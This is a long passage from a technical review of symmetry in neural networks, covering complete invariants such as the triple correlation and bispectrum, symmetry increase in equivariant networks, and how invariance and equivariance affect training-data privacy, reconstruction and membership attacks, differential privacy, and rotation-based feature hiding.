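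The row can then be rebuilt wave by wave. Once a phase is chosen for the one-cycle wave, setting j = k = 1 gives the phase of the two-cycle wave, setting j = 1 and k = 2 gives the next, and so on. Because the row wraps round, this sequence eventually returns to the one-cycle wave, and the phase computed there matches the chosen one only if the choice corresponds to shifting the original row by a whole number of positions. The result is therefore the original row or one of its shifts.

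The chain breaks if a wave is missing, so the theorem requires every wave to have a nonzero size. (For groups in which the order of transformations matters, the waves' coefficients are matrices, which must be invertible.) For example, (10, 5, 0, 5) and (8, 1, 2, 9) are not shifts of each other, but all their triple correlations agree, including T(1, 1), which is 750 for both. The wave that alternates between neighbouring positions is missing from both rows, since 10 − 5 + 0 − 5 and 8 − 1 + 2 − 9 are both zero. Both rows contain the same single remaining wave, displaced by about 0.6 of a position between them.

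Sanborn and Miolane argue that noise makes it infinitely unlikely that a coefficient will be exactly zero in a real image. This is reasonable for data that nobody has tampered with, but an attacker can look for inputs that make a coefficient zero or nearly zero.

The layer also produces many more numbers than max-pooling, which keeps one per filter. For a group of size |G|, the layer produces |G|(|G| + 1)/2 per filter, which is 36 for eight rotations and 1,176 for the 48 rotations and reflections of a cube.

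### Accuracy and the search for look-alikes

Sanborn and Miolane compared the layer with max-pooling in small networks with similar numbers of weights. Replacing max-pooling with the layer raised accuracy from 95.23% to 96.53% on randomly rotated MNIST digits, and from 92.17% to 93.06% when the digits were also reflected. On ModelNet10, a collection of three-dimensional objects, accuracy rose by 1.84 points with the rotations of a cube and by 3.49 points with reflections added.

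They also tested for excessive invariance. For each of 100 MNIST digits, they started from a random image and adjusted it until its features just before the network's final classifier matched the digit's. With max-pooling, every search found an image that looked nothing like the digit, whereas every search with the triple-correlation layer ended at the digit or a transformed copy of it.

This is good evidence that the layer removes an easy attack, but the theorem does not cover the whole network. It applies to the responses of one filter at a time, and the network loses information before that point. In the version for eight rotations, 24 filters, each in eight orientations, reduce an image of 256 pixels to 192 numbers, so the image can change in at least 64 independent directions without affecting any of them. Different images with identical features must therefore exist, even though none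 of the 100 searches ended at one.

The layer also treats each filter separately. Its output doesn't change if one filter's responses shift by one position while another's stay where they are, even though rotating the image would shift both.

### Complete invariants at lower cost

Many of the triple correlations are redundant. In *The Selective G-Bispectrum and its Inversion*, Mataigne, Mathe and colleagues (2024) start from the bispectrum, which expresses the same information in terms of waves, and keep only the entries needed to rebuild the signal step by step. For a group of size |G|, the output then grows in proportion to |G| instead of |G|². They prove that the selection is complete for several common families of groups, again provided that no coefficient is zero.

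Their accuracies on transformed digits and on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters, show when completeness makes a difference:

| Data and group | Filters | Average pooling | Max-pooling | Selective bispectrum | Triple correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 8 rotations | 24 | 74% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| MNIST, 8 rotations and reflections | 4 | 60% | 78% | 93% | 96% |
| EMNIST, 8 rotations | 24 | 40% | 76% | 77% | 80% |
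| EMNIST, 8 rotations and reflections | 20 | 38% | 71% | 74% | 79% |

With only two filters, max-pooling scored below 60% on MNIST, while both complete layers stayed above 85%. With more filters, max-pooling catches up, because the network then confuses two images only if they share many maxima. But high accuracy doesn't imply security here. The max-pooling network in which Sanborn and Miolane found a look-alike for every target had 24 filters and was about 95% accurate.

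The selective bispectrum scored slightly below the triple correlation, although both are complete. Mataigne and colleagues suspect that the redundant numbers in the triple correlation help a classifier of limited size tell inputs apart.

*bispectrum* (Mathe, Mataigne and colleagues, 2026) has since turned the method into a software library for seven combinations of group and data. As a pooling layer, the method matched five alternatives on PatchCamelyon, which contains microscope images of tissue. On OrganMNIST3D, which contains three-dimensional organ scans, it was 5 points more accurate than max-pooling. For images on a sphere, the coefficients do not meet the condition of the completeness theorem. Mathe and colleagues offer a version that let them reconstruct every test signal, but they have not proved that it is complete.

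### Distinct does not mean far apart

Completeness guarantees that inputs from different orbits get different values, but it sets no minimum on the difference. Adding 0.01 to the first and third entries of the two rows with identical triple correlations, and subtracting 0.01 from the others, gives (10.01, 4.99, 0.01, 4.99) and (8.01, 0.99, 2.01, 8.99). No wave is missing now, so the theorem applies and the layer separates them. But T(1, 1) is 749.5 for one and 751.1 for the other, and none of their triple correlations differs by more than 0.3%, although the rows are about 4.5 apart even after the shift that aligns them best. To distinguish them, a classifier must react to tiny differences in its features, so small errors in those features could change its answer.

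A small change to the input can also cause a large change in the output. Raising the 10 in (10, 5, 0, 5) to 10.1 increases T(0, 0), the sum of the cubes, by about 30. Later layers can shrink or magnify such changes, and completeness doesn't limit them either. A claim of protection against small pixel perturbations therefore needs separate evidence. Sanborn and Miolane did not test any attack with a limit on pixel changes. Mataigne and colleagues describe their layer as robust to adversarial attacks, but they tested completeness, by recovering three signals from their selective bispectra.

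Scattering transforms, by contrast, produce invariants by repeatedly filtering a signal and taking absolute values. Mathe and colleagues note that these invariants are stable but generally incomplete, because they discard information about how the phases at different scales relate.

### Symmetric inputs can become more symmetric

An equivariant network can lose information before any pooling if the input is symmetric. Suppose a transformation g leaves the input x unchanged. Then g f(x) = f(gx) = f(x), so g also leaves the output unchanged. The output's stabiliser therefore contains the input's, and it may also contain transformations that change the input. *Reducing Symmetry Increase in Equivariant Neural Networks* (Lin, Cen and colleagues, 2026) works out when the output must have these extra symmetries.

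Suppose a network summarises a group of atoms by an arrow in space that rotates and reflects with them. Three of the atoms are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and a fourth is at its centre. Turning the triangle by 120 degrees in its plane leaves it unchanged, so the arrow must also stay unchanged, which means it is either perpendicular to the plane or has length zero. Reflecting the triangle in its plane also leaves it unchanged but would reverse a perpendicular arrow, so the arrow must have length zero. This holds for every orientation of the triangle, and also for a larger triangle or a square, so the arrow cannot distinguish between them.

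Features of higher degree record finer angular patterns than an arrow, which has degree 1. According to Lin and colleagues, the degree and the shape together determine how much of the orientation a feature can retain:

| Degree | Triangle | Square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 | Tilt of the plane only | Tilt of the plane only |
| 3 | Full orientation | Nothing |
| 4 | Tilt of the plane only | Full orientation |
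| 5 | Full orientation | Nothing |
| 6 | All except a 60-degree turn within the plane | Full orientation |

Making the network larger does not help. Lin and colleagues gave two kinds of equivariant network a symmetric figure and a rotated copy, and varied the number of layers and channels. The largest difference between the two outputs was either above 0.001 or below 0.000001 (the size of rounding errors), and the theory predicted which. They also used features of a single degree to predict how easily an electric field displaces the charge in QM9 molecules. The error was substantially higher for molecules whose symmetry forced those features to zero.

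The remedy is to include features whose degrees suit the symmetries in the data, because a combination of features retains everything that each one retains. Unlike relaxing the constraint, this keeps the network exactly equivariant. Lin and colleagues prove that with suitable features, a flexible enough network can approximate any smooth equivariant function without adding unwanted symmetry, except on a negligible part of the data.

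Exact symmetry is common in molecules and rare in photographs, but approximate symmetry has a similar effect. If one atom of the triangle moves slightly, the arrow can become short instead of zero. A later layer that used this arrow to determine the triangle's orientation would get a weak signal that depends on the size and direction of the displacement.

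## Does symmetry keep training data private?

Built-in invariance hides which member of a training example's orbit was used in training, but everything else about the example may still leak. If a network is invariant to quarter-turns, an attacker can't tell from its weights whether a hospital scan was upright or sideways, but may be able to recover the scan.

The proof is short. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ. Since f(gx; θ) = f(x; θ) for every θ, a small change to any weight changes both sides by the same amount, so

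∇_θ f(gx; θ) = ∇_θ f(x; θ),

where ∇_θ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Elbaz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks*, prove this as a lemma. The loss depends on the input only through the network's output, so its gradients are equal too. For an equivariant network, the label y has to move with the input, and the loss ℓ must not change when the output and the label move together. Then ℓ(f(gx), gy) = ℓ(g f(x), gy) = ℓ(f(x), y), and the gradients are again equal.

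A hospital that trains on a sideways scan therefore sends exactly the gradient it would have sent for the upright one. Training builds the final weights out of such gradients, so the weights cannot reveal the orientation either. No attack on the gradients or weights can get round this, even with unlimited computation. (The features inside an equivariant network do turn with the input, so hiding an input from a server that reads those features is a separate problem.)

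The symmetry has to hold for every θ, not just for the weights that training reaches. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both weights are 1, and the training example is (1, 5) with the label 10. The prediction is 6 in either order. But the gradient of the squared error is 2(6 − 10) × (1, 5) = (−8, −40), and for (5, 1) it is (−40, −8), so anyone who sees the gradient can tell which order the inputs were in. If the model instead predicts a(x₁ + x₂) with a single shared weight a = 1, the gradient is −48 in both cases. A network that has learned its invariance from rotated copies is like the model with two weights, and so is a network with the temporary position signal of Michaeli and colleagues while the signal is on. Rounding can also leave small differences between gradients that should be equal.

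### How much is hidden?

If an attacker knows everything about an example except which of the n members of its orbit is the original, the attacker lacks at most log₂ n bits of information. For the eight rotations and reflections of a square image, this is 3 bits, whereas an MNIST digit stored as 784 pixels of 8 bits each takes up 6,272 bits. A plus sign looks the same after all eight transformations, so in that case the attacker lacks no information.

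Three bits is an upper limit, and the uncertainty is often lower because an attacker can guess the orientation. If 93% of the images are upright and each of the other seven versions makes up 1%, the uncertainty is about 0.56 bits. Lawrence and colleagues found strongly preferred orientations in every dataset of molecules, materials and three-dimensional objects that they tested.

Larger groups hide more bits, but rarely ones that matter. The atoms of a 20-atom molecule can be numbered in 20! ways, so hiding the numbering hides 61 bits. But a drug company wants to hide which molecules it is testing, not the arbitrary numbering its software assigns. A molecule's position and orientation in space are similarly arbitrary. Designers choose a group because its transformations do not affect the answer, and data owners seldom want to protect such details.

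### Reconstructing images from the weights

Elbaz and colleagues tested whether attackers can recover the rest of the image. They took two attacks that work on ordinary networks and applied them to invariant ones. The simpler attack, activation maximisation, starts from random noise and adjusts it to raise the network's score for a chosen class.

The other attack, which Haim and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a theorem about training. Suppose that multiplying all of a network's weights by a constant multiplies its output by some power of that constant, and that training continues long after the network labels every example correctly. The weights then approach, up to an overall scale, a sum over the training examples:

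θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇_θ f(xᵢ; θ),

where yᵢ is the label, 1 or −1, and λᵢ is a coefficient that is zero except for the examples nearest to the decision boundary. The attacker knows θ and searches for images and coefficients that make the two sides match.

Elbaz and colleagues trained the target networks, which had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, to tell odd digits from even ones. They made the networks invariant by averaging their outputs over all transformed versions of the input. The largest group of transformations contained all eight rotations and reflections of a square. Elbaz and colleagues ran each attack with 1,000 candidate images and measured how much each training image differed in structure from its closest reconstruction, in whatever orientation matched best.

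Both attacks did badly. Many reconstructions were close to the orbit average, which is the average of all the transformed versions of a training image. This average still reveals something about the image. For a 784-pixel digit, it contains 392 independent values under left-right reflection and 105 under the group of eight transformations.

Elbaz and colleagues offer a partial explanation. The attack's objective is invariant, so each step of the search is equivariant and can never remove a symmetry that the candidate already has. In the example of pairs, a search that reaches (3, 3) gets a gradient with two equal entries and can only move to another pair of equal numbers. But a random starting image almost certainly has no symmetry, and the argument doesn't explain why the search would reach a symmetric image. Elbaz and colleagues say that the reason for the failure is still unclear.

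The averaging inside these networks may partly explain this. If a neuron computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is active (its value is positive) for both orders of the input, its output averaged over the two orders is (w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂)/2, and the gradient for each weight is (x₁ + x₂)/2. This gradient is 3 for (1, 5), for (5, 1) and for their average, (3, 3), so an attacker who sees only this gradient cannot tell the average from the real input. A neuron that is active for only one order does distinguish the average from the real input. For example, a neuron that computes x₁ − x₂ is active for (5, 1) but not for (3, 3). A real network contains both kinds of neuron, so its weights may hold information that the standard attack fails to use.

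### What the attacker knows about the data

Elbaz and colleagues then improved the weight-matching attack in two ways. One version, SAME-GD, regularly mixes in the asymmetric part of an earlier candidate so that the search cannot settle on a symmetric image. The other generates each candidate with a convolutional network and adjusts that network's weights instead of the pixels. Such networks tend to produce smooth shapes like those in real pictures, so this gives the attacker an image prior, a built-in expectation of what images look like. These are the average dissimilarities, where lower values mean better reconstructions:

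| Data | Group size | Training images | Activation maximisation | Weight matching | with SAME-GD | with image prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 50 | 0.482 | 0.464 | 0.429 | 0.285 |
| MNIST | 8 | 50 | 0.490 | 0.471 | 0.465 | 0.314 |
| MNIST | 8 | 100 | 0.494 | 0.471 | 0.469 | 0.323 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 50 | 0.446 | 0.346 | 0.369 | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 100 | 0.463 | 0.371 | 0.370 | not reported |

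With eight symmetries and 50 digits, the image prior reduced the dissimilarity by a third. The network and its symmetry had not changed, so the standard attack's poor results were due to the attack itself. On CIFAR-10, SAME-GD made the reconstructions slightly worse with 50 images and no better with 100. Elbaz and colleagues report no CIFAR-10 results for the image prior, and they call their experiments preliminary. They did not test networks that get their symmetry from shared weights, like those of Cohen and Welling.

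Averages also turn up in networks without symmetry. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that the weight-matching attack on an ordinary two-layer network can have infinitely many perfect solutions. If two training examples have the same label and activate the same neurons, some weighted average of them can replace both. An example can also be split in two, such as (1, 5) into (0, 5) and (2, 5), each with half the coefficient. The sum stays the same as long as both new points keep the original's label and activate the same neurons. If some direction in the input space is missing from the training data, as when a corner pixel is black in every image, false solutions can lie any distance from the real data.

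Refael and colleagues tested which solution an attack finds by training a network on 500 random points at distance 1 from the origin, then starting the attack from guesses at various distances. Every run matched the weights about equally well, but the further the starting distance was from 1, the further the recovered points were from the real ones. They also trained on CIFAR-10 images, whose pixels normally run from 0 to 1, after adding a constant to every pixel without telling the attacker. With a constant of 5, the attack failed completely, and the reconstructions looked like averages of several images.

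Refael and colleagues suggest adding a secret constant as a defence, but acknowledge that it is not provably safe, because an attacker might infer the range of the data from the model. In both studies, the attack did worse when the attacker knew less about what the data look like. Relying on that ignorance is weak protection for medical scans, because anyone can learn what they look like from published ones.

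### Gradients from graph networks

Graph networks are a harder test because they are symmetric under every renumbering of the nodes. *GRAIN* (Drencheva, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) recovers whole molecules from the gradients that such a network sends during shared training. The attacker is the server that collects the gradients. It follows the protocol and only reads what it receives.

The attack uses the fact that when a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, the gradients of those weights contain information about the inputs. Suppose three input numbers mark whether an atom is carbon, oxygen or nitrogen. If a molecule contains no nitrogen, the weights that multiply the nitrogen number don't affect the output, so their gradients are zero. More generally, each column of the weight gradient is a weighted sum of the atoms' input vectors. An attacker can therefore test whether a proposed atom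 fits by checking whether its vector is a weighted sum of those columns. Renumbering the atoms does not change the gradient, so the attacker doesn't need to know the numbering.

The rest of the attack is a puzzle with a check at every stage:

1. List every possible combination of atom properties, such as element and number of bonds, and discard those that fail the test.
2. Join the surviving atoms into small neighbourhoods, compute what the first layer would output for each, and test these outputs against the gradient of the next layer.
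3. Repeat with larger neighbourhoods, then fit the pieces together until the gradient of the complete molecule matches the one received.

On Tox21, a collection of molecules tested for toxicity, GRAIN recovered 68% of the molecules exactly from one common type of graph network and 75% from another. An older general-purpose attack, which adjusts made-up data until its gradient matches the real one, recovered 1% and 2%. Someone who tested only the older attack might have wrongly concluded that graph networks keep molecules private.

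GRAIN works only if each feature has a finite list of possible values and the molecule has fewer atoms than the layer has channels (300 in these tests). Across the chemical datasets, it recovered 81.9% of molecules with up to 15 non-hydrogen atoms, 43.6% of those with 16 to 25, and 5.1% of larger ones. The score does not depend on how the atoms are numbered, so the hidden numbering does not explain this decline. *FedGIG* (2024) describes another gradient attack on graph networks, which uses a trained model to restore local patterns such as rings and chains.

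### Symmetry may weaken a quantum defence

Some researchers expect quantum models to resist gradient attacks without any added defence. *Adversarial Robustness in Distributed Quantum Machine Learning* (2025), a review, describes their argument that recovering the data requires solving polynomial equations whose degree grows exponentially with the number of qubits. But this protection requires a highly expressive circuit with many adjustable parameters, and a symmetry constraint makes a circuit less expressive.

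*Prospects of Privacy Advantage in Quantum Machine Learning* (2024) relates the difficulty of the attack to the circuit's Lie algebra, which describes the directions in which combinations of the circuit's basic operations can move the quantum state. For certain circuits, an attacker can use the gradients to recover a "snapshot" in time polynomial in the dimension of this algebra. The snapshot is a list of numbers that summarises the encoded input, and the attacker still has to work back from it to the data.

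The algebra is small for circuits that treat all qubits alike. *Enabling Lie-Algebraic Classical Simulation beyond Free Fermions* (2026) gives its dimension for n qubits as (n + 3)(n + 2)(n + 1)/6 − 1, which is 91,880 for 80 qubits. Without any restriction, it would be 4⁸⁰ − 1, a 49-digit number. Together, these results suggest that permutation symmetry makes snapshot recovery easier, so it could remove the protection the circuit's complexity was supposed to give. This is an inference, since neither paper attacks an equivariant model. *A Numerical Gradient Inversion Attack in Variational Quantum Neural-Networks* (2025) reports a successful attack on quantum networks in general, which estimates gradients numerically and smooths away the many false minima that trap an ordinary search.

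### Was this record in the training set?

In a membership inference attack, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. If the model was trained on patients with a certain disease, learning that a patient's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Invariance does not prevent this attack and even makes it slightly easier, because a rotated copy of a training image gets exactly the same output as the original.

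The simplest version of the attack guesses that a record was in the training data if the model labels it correctly. Suppose a model labels every training example correctly and 80% of new ones. The attacker then guesses correctly for all the training examples and for the 20% of new examples that the model gets wrong. If the two kinds are equally common, the attacker is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2020) gives the general rule that the advantage over a coin toss is half the gap between training and test accuracy. A symmetry that suits the task can narrow this gap by helping the network generalise, but so can more data, and neither removes it entirely.

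Built-in invariance may protect training data slightly better than augmentation does. *Membership-Doctor* (2022) reports that attacks on models trained with augmentation work better when the attacker uses augmentation too. Submitting all eight versions of an image to an exactly invariant network gives the attacker no more information than submitting one.

The best evidence on permutation symmetry comes from drug discovery. In *Publishing neural networks in drug discovery might compromise training data privacy*, Krüger, Östman and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict molecular properties from six kinds of input, then attacked the models using only their outputs. They counted how many training molecules an attack could identify before wrongly identifying one that was not in the training data. With 859 training molecules, attacks identified between 9 and 26 for most kinds of input, compared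 with 2 by guessing. In one example, two attacks combined identified 53.

Graph networks leaked the least: the attacks identified a share of molecules that was on average 66% lower than for the other inputs. On the two larger datasets, of 48,837 and 137,853 molecules, graph networks were the only models for which the attacks did no better than chance. They were no less accurate than the other models, so the extra privacy did not come from learning less.

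Permutation symmetry is unlikely to be the explanation. Four of the other five inputs were fingerprints, which list the chemical fragments in a molecule. A fingerprint does not depend on how the atoms are numbered, so a model that reads one is as unaffected by the numbering as a graph network. In the study's 2024 preprint, Krüger and colleagues also mention that the attacks they used may work less well against graph networks, which is worth testing after the experience with GRAIN.

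### A guarantee that comes from noise

Differential privacy does not depend on which attack someone tries. It limits how much one person's data can change the outcome of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one example, M a training method that uses random numbers, and S any set of possible trained networks. The method is private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

This ε measures privacy and is unrelated to the limit on pixel changes. If ε is 2, including a person's data can make any outcome at most 7.4 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ, often 0.00001. If ε is 8, the factor is nearly 3,000.

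Symmetry alone does not provide differential privacy for any ε. If no noise is added and all other random choices are fixed, adding one image to the training set generally changes the final weights. The weights produced with that image then have probability 1 when it is included and 0 when it is not.

DP-SGD, the standard method for private training, limits the influence of each example and hides what remains under noise. At each step it does the following:

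1. It computes a separate gradient for every example in a batch.
2. It clips the gradients, shrinking any that is longer than a limit C to length C.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.
4. It divides the result by the batch size and uses it to update the weights.

A running account of all the steps gives the total ε.

The noise limits accuracy, especially in large networks. In a network with k free parameters, the noise vector has length about σC√k, while a clipped gradient is never longer than C, regardless of k. Larger networks therefore have more noise for the same amount of signal, and cutting the number of free parameters to a quarter halves the noise. Since weight sharing reduces the number of free parameters, an equivariant network might learn more under the same privacy guarantee.

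### Equivariant networks with fewer parameters

Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2023) tested this idea on images in *Equivariant Differentially Private Deep Learning*. On CIFAR-10, they used σ = 5, C = 2 and batches of 8,192 images. With these settings, the averaged gradient can't be longer than 2. The averaged noise has a length of about 0.6 in their network of 256,000 parameters, but it would be about 3.6 in a network of 8.9 million, the size of the previous record holder.

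Equivariant networks usually contain batch normalisation, which rescales each image's features using averages over the whole batch. Each image's gradient then depends on the other images, so clipping gradients no longer limits the influence of each image. Hölzl and colleagues therefore first had to design replacement layers that rescale each image separately and respect the symmetry.

The table compares the accuracy of their network, which was built for quarter-turns and reflections, with their own reproduction of the previous record holder. In each row, both networks have the same privacy guarantee:

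| ε | Equivariant, 256,000 parameters | Ordinary, 8.9 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.6% | 52.8% |
| 2 | 72.1% | 62.6% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 72.4% |
| 6 | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| 8 | 81.6% | 80.4% |

The equivariant network at ε = 2 was about as accurate as the ordinary one at ε = 4, so a designer could use the gain for stronger privacy instead of higher accuracy. At ε = 2, it also trained in about 6 hours, compared with 41 for the ordinary network, partly because it needed fewer altered copies of each image. Some of the accuracy gap arose because the reproduction of the ordinary network was less accurate than the original, which reached 65.9% at ε = 2 and 81.4% at ε = 8. Compared with the original results, the equivariant network gained about 6 points at ε = 2 and almost nothing at ε = 8.

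The two networks also differ in depth and design, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry. Hölzl and colleagues shrank each type of network, which gives a better comparison. The equivariant network became more accurate under private training as they reduced it to about 250,000 parameters, a tenth of the size of the ordinary network with the same layout. Shrinking the ordinary network did not raise its accuracy much. They suggest that the ordinary network needs separate filters for each orientation of a feature and soon has too few as it shrinks, whereas the equivariant network reuses the same filters across orientations.

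More symmetry did not make the networks more accurate. With roughly equal numbers of parameters and ε = 2, the network for quarter-turns and reflections reached 71.9% accuracy, the one for 16 rotations reached 66.3%, and the one for all rotations reached 45.7%. Hölzl and colleagues also reduced the symmetry in the last part of their networks, because photographs are usually upright. The finished network is therefore not invariant to the whole group, and its gradients may reveal part of an image's orientation.

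Haq, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Equivariant Quantum Clustering with Differential Privacy*, simulated a quantum model that sorts records such as network logs into groups. Imposing symmetry cut its parameters from 112 to 24. They also ran a control that Hölzl and colleagues did not, sharing parameters at random to leave the same number, and found no significant difference in performance. This suggests that the number of parameters mattered more than the symmetry. However, rotations and reflections have no meaning for network logs, so there was no real symmetry to exploit.

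Their privacy figures call for caution. They report that membership attacks succeeded 38.3% of the time against their model and 61.7% against ordinary methods. If half the tested records were in the training data, an attacker who reversed every guess would also succeed 61.7% of the time against their model.

### Shaping the noise to fit the symmetry

Ordinary DP-SGD adds equally strong noise to every parameter. In an equivariant network, each filter is a sum of fixed patterns that respect the symmetry, and training sets the coefficient of each pattern. The same change to two coefficients can have very different effects on the output. Ionides, in *Equivariant Differentially Private Deep Learning: Exploiting Symmetry under Privacy* (2026), therefore gives each coefficient a scale, which is small if its pattern affects the output strongly. The method divides each entry of the gradient by its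 scale, clips and adds noise as usual, then multiplies by the scales again.

For example, suppose two coefficients have scales of 2 and 0.5, and the usual noise has a standard deviation of 1. After the final multiplication, the noise has a standard deviation of 2 for the first coefficient, whose pattern has a weak effect, and 0.5 for the second. The privacy guarantee is the same as for ordinary DP-SGD, because the rescaled numbers are clipped and given noise in the standard way, and multiplying the noisy result by constants chosen before training reveals nothing more about the data.

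Ionides compared the two methods on rotated MNIST digits. As a control, a third version assigned the same scales to the wrong coefficients. The figures are accuracies with their standard errors:

| ε | Ordinary noise | Scales shuffled | Scales matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 46.3 ± 1.3% | 45.7 ± 1.5% | 44.2 ± 1.8% |
| 0.64 | 46.9 ± 3.5% | 51.8 ± 3.7% | 52.9 ± 2.5% |
| 0.94 | 68.0 ± 1.8% | 60.9 ± 3.7% | 72.1 ± 1.7% |
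| 1.61 | 84.9 ± 0.4% | 84.9 ± 0.5% | 85.2 ± 0.7% |
| 3.97 | 89.9 ± 0.2% | 89.7 ± 0.2% | 89.9 ± 0.2% |

The results in the table are more mixed than the consistent improvement Ionides describes. The matched scales were 4 points better at ε = 0.94 and 6 points better at 0.64, where the errors are large. They were slightly worse at 0.48 and made no real difference from 1.61 upwards. The shuffled version did much worse than the matched one only at 0.94, so the evidence that the match itself matters comes mostly from that row. A second dataset, of rotated pictures of clothes, also showed gains.

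### Does the noise break the symmetry?

Adding noise to the coefficients leaves equivariance intact, because the network is equivariant whatever values the coefficients take (see the section on training). Clipping also preserves equivariance, because it multiplies all the coefficients' gradients by the same number. So do Ionides's scales, which only change how far each coefficient moves.

If the program stores the four entries of that section's two-input layer separately and adds independent noise to each, the first step breaks the symmetry:

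```
Before the noise      After the noise
 2.0  −1.0             2.3  −1.2
−1.0   2.0            −0.9   1.8
```

Averaging the entries that should be equal restores the symmetry of the matrix on the right, giving 2.05 on one diagonal and −1.05 on the other. This step uses no private data, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee. It also reduces the noise, because the average of two independent errors is typically about 0.7 times as large as one of them.

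One network can therefore have both kinds of protection. In an exactly invariant network, an image and its rotated copy produce the same gradient before clipping, and so the same gradient after it. The trained weights still reveal nothing about which version was used in training. Only the clipping and the noise limit what the weights reveal about anything else in the image.

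## Can rotating the features hide them from a server?

A secret rotation can disguise a network's features while still letting a server compute with them. But every rotation leaves the lengths of the features and the angles between them visible, and nobody has proved that the published designs hide the rest.

The method relies on equivariance. A user applies a secret transformation g to the data x and sends gx to the server. The server computes f(gx), which equals g f(x), and the user undoes g to get f(x). Suppose a server triples every number it receives, and a user wants to triple 5 and 10 without revealing them. The user multiplies both by a secret 4 and sends 20 and 40. The server returns 60 and 120, and the user divides by 4 to get 15 and 30. The server can't determine either original number, but it can calculate that the second is twice the first.

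*SoK* (Khan, Budzys and colleagues, 2024) notes that the high cost of machine learning leads many data scientists to run it on other companies' computers. This creates demand for a way to hide the features from the server.

### The established alternative

Homomorphic encryption also lets a server compute on data it can't read. Anyone can add and multiply the encrypted numbers, and decrypting the result gives the sum or product of the originals.

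Its security rests on a stated assumption, which for most current schemes is that a problem called learning with errors is hard to solve. The key is a long list of secret numbers s₁, s₂ and so on. An attacker can collect equations such as 3s₁ + 5s₂ ≈ 4, in which the arithmetic wraps round at a fixed limit and a small random error makes each equation slightly wrong. School algebra would reveal the key if there were no errors, but with errors and hundreds of unknowns or more, no known method finds it in a feasible time. Cryptographers have proved that anyone who could learn something about the encrypted data could solve this problem. The assumption could be false, but mathematicians know exactly which problem they would have to solve to break it.

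### One secret angle

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Complex-Valued Neural Networks for Privacy Protection*, proposed a faster disguise based on rotation. The rotation acts on the features, not on the picture. The user's device runs the first layers of the network, called the encoder, which turn the image into a list of feature values. It pairs each value with a decoy, a number that contains no private information about the image, and treats the pair as a point in the plane. It then rotates all the points by the same secret angle. (A complex number represents a point in the plane, hence the name of the network.)

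For example, suppose the real feature values are 3 and 2, the decoys are 1 and 5, and the secret angle is 53.13 degrees. Rotating a point (u, v) by this angle gives (0.6u − 0.8v, 0.8u + 0.6v). The server sees only the last column:

| Step | Real value and decoy | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| First feature | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Second feature | (2, 5) | (−2.8, 4.6) |
| Twice the first minus the second | (4, −3) | (4.8, 1.4) |
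| Modified ReLU | (2, −1.5) | (2.4, 0.7) |

The device rotates (2.4, 0.7) back to (2, −1.5), keeps the 2 and discards the −1.5. It then runs the last layers of the network, called the decoder, to produce the label.

*Rotation-Equivariant Neural Networks for Privacy Protection* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) extended this to d dimensions, with d − 1 decoys for each real value. The same group's *Deep Quaternion Features for Privacy Protection*, from earlier that year, had described the three-dimensional case using quaternions, a number system suited to rotations in space.

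### Layers that commute with the rotation

Every layer on the server has to be equivariant to the rotation. A convolution adds up weighted features and treats the real value and its decoys alike, so it already commutes with the rotation if the designer leaves out the added constant. Zhang and colleagues change the other common layers as follows:

- Instead of replacing negative numbers with zero, ReLU leaves a point alone if its length is at least a constant C, and otherwise multiplies the point by its length divided by C. In the example, C is 10 and the length is 5, so the point shrinks by half.
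- Batch normalisation divides each point by the typical length of the points in the batch, and no longer subtracts an average.
- Max-pooling keeps the longest point in each block.
- Dropout, which randomly sets some features to zero during training, removes whole points.

Average pooling needs no change. Neither do skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

The ordinary ReLU would fail in the example. It turns (4, −3) into (4, 0) but leaves the rotated version, (4.8, 1.4), unchanged, so rotating back gives (4, −3).

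Equivariance guarantees that the secret angle does not affect the result, but the decoys still affect it. If the decoy output in the example had been 0 instead of −3, the point would have had length 4, and the new ReLU would have multiplied it by 0.4. The device would have received 1.6 instead of 2. An appendix to the paper treats the real values and the decoys as if they passed through the server separately, but that is true only of layers such as the convolution. Training therefore has to make the network accurate despite interference from the decoys.

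### What it costs

Zhang and colleagues converted several standard image networks. Their encoders gained some layers, so the table also includes an ordinary network with the same additions. The figures are classification error rates, and some versions were not tested in five dimensions:

| Network and images | Ordinary | Ordinary, extra layers | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 21.5% | 18.0% | 11.5% | 11.4% |
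| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 53.3% | 44.4% | 44.4% | 44.9% | – |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 50.6% | 44.9% | 50.9% | 42.1% | – |
| VGG-16, 200 bird species | 56.8% | 63.5% | 78.5% | 70.9% | – |
| AlexNet, faces | 14.2% | 9.5% | 15.9% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as mild, but on bird photographs the three-dimensional network's error rate was 14 points higher than the ordinary network's. In other rows of the table its error rate was lower, in one case by 8 points. Hiding a feature can't by itself improve a network, so these gains must come from other differences in design or training. The table therefore doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by hiding the features alone.

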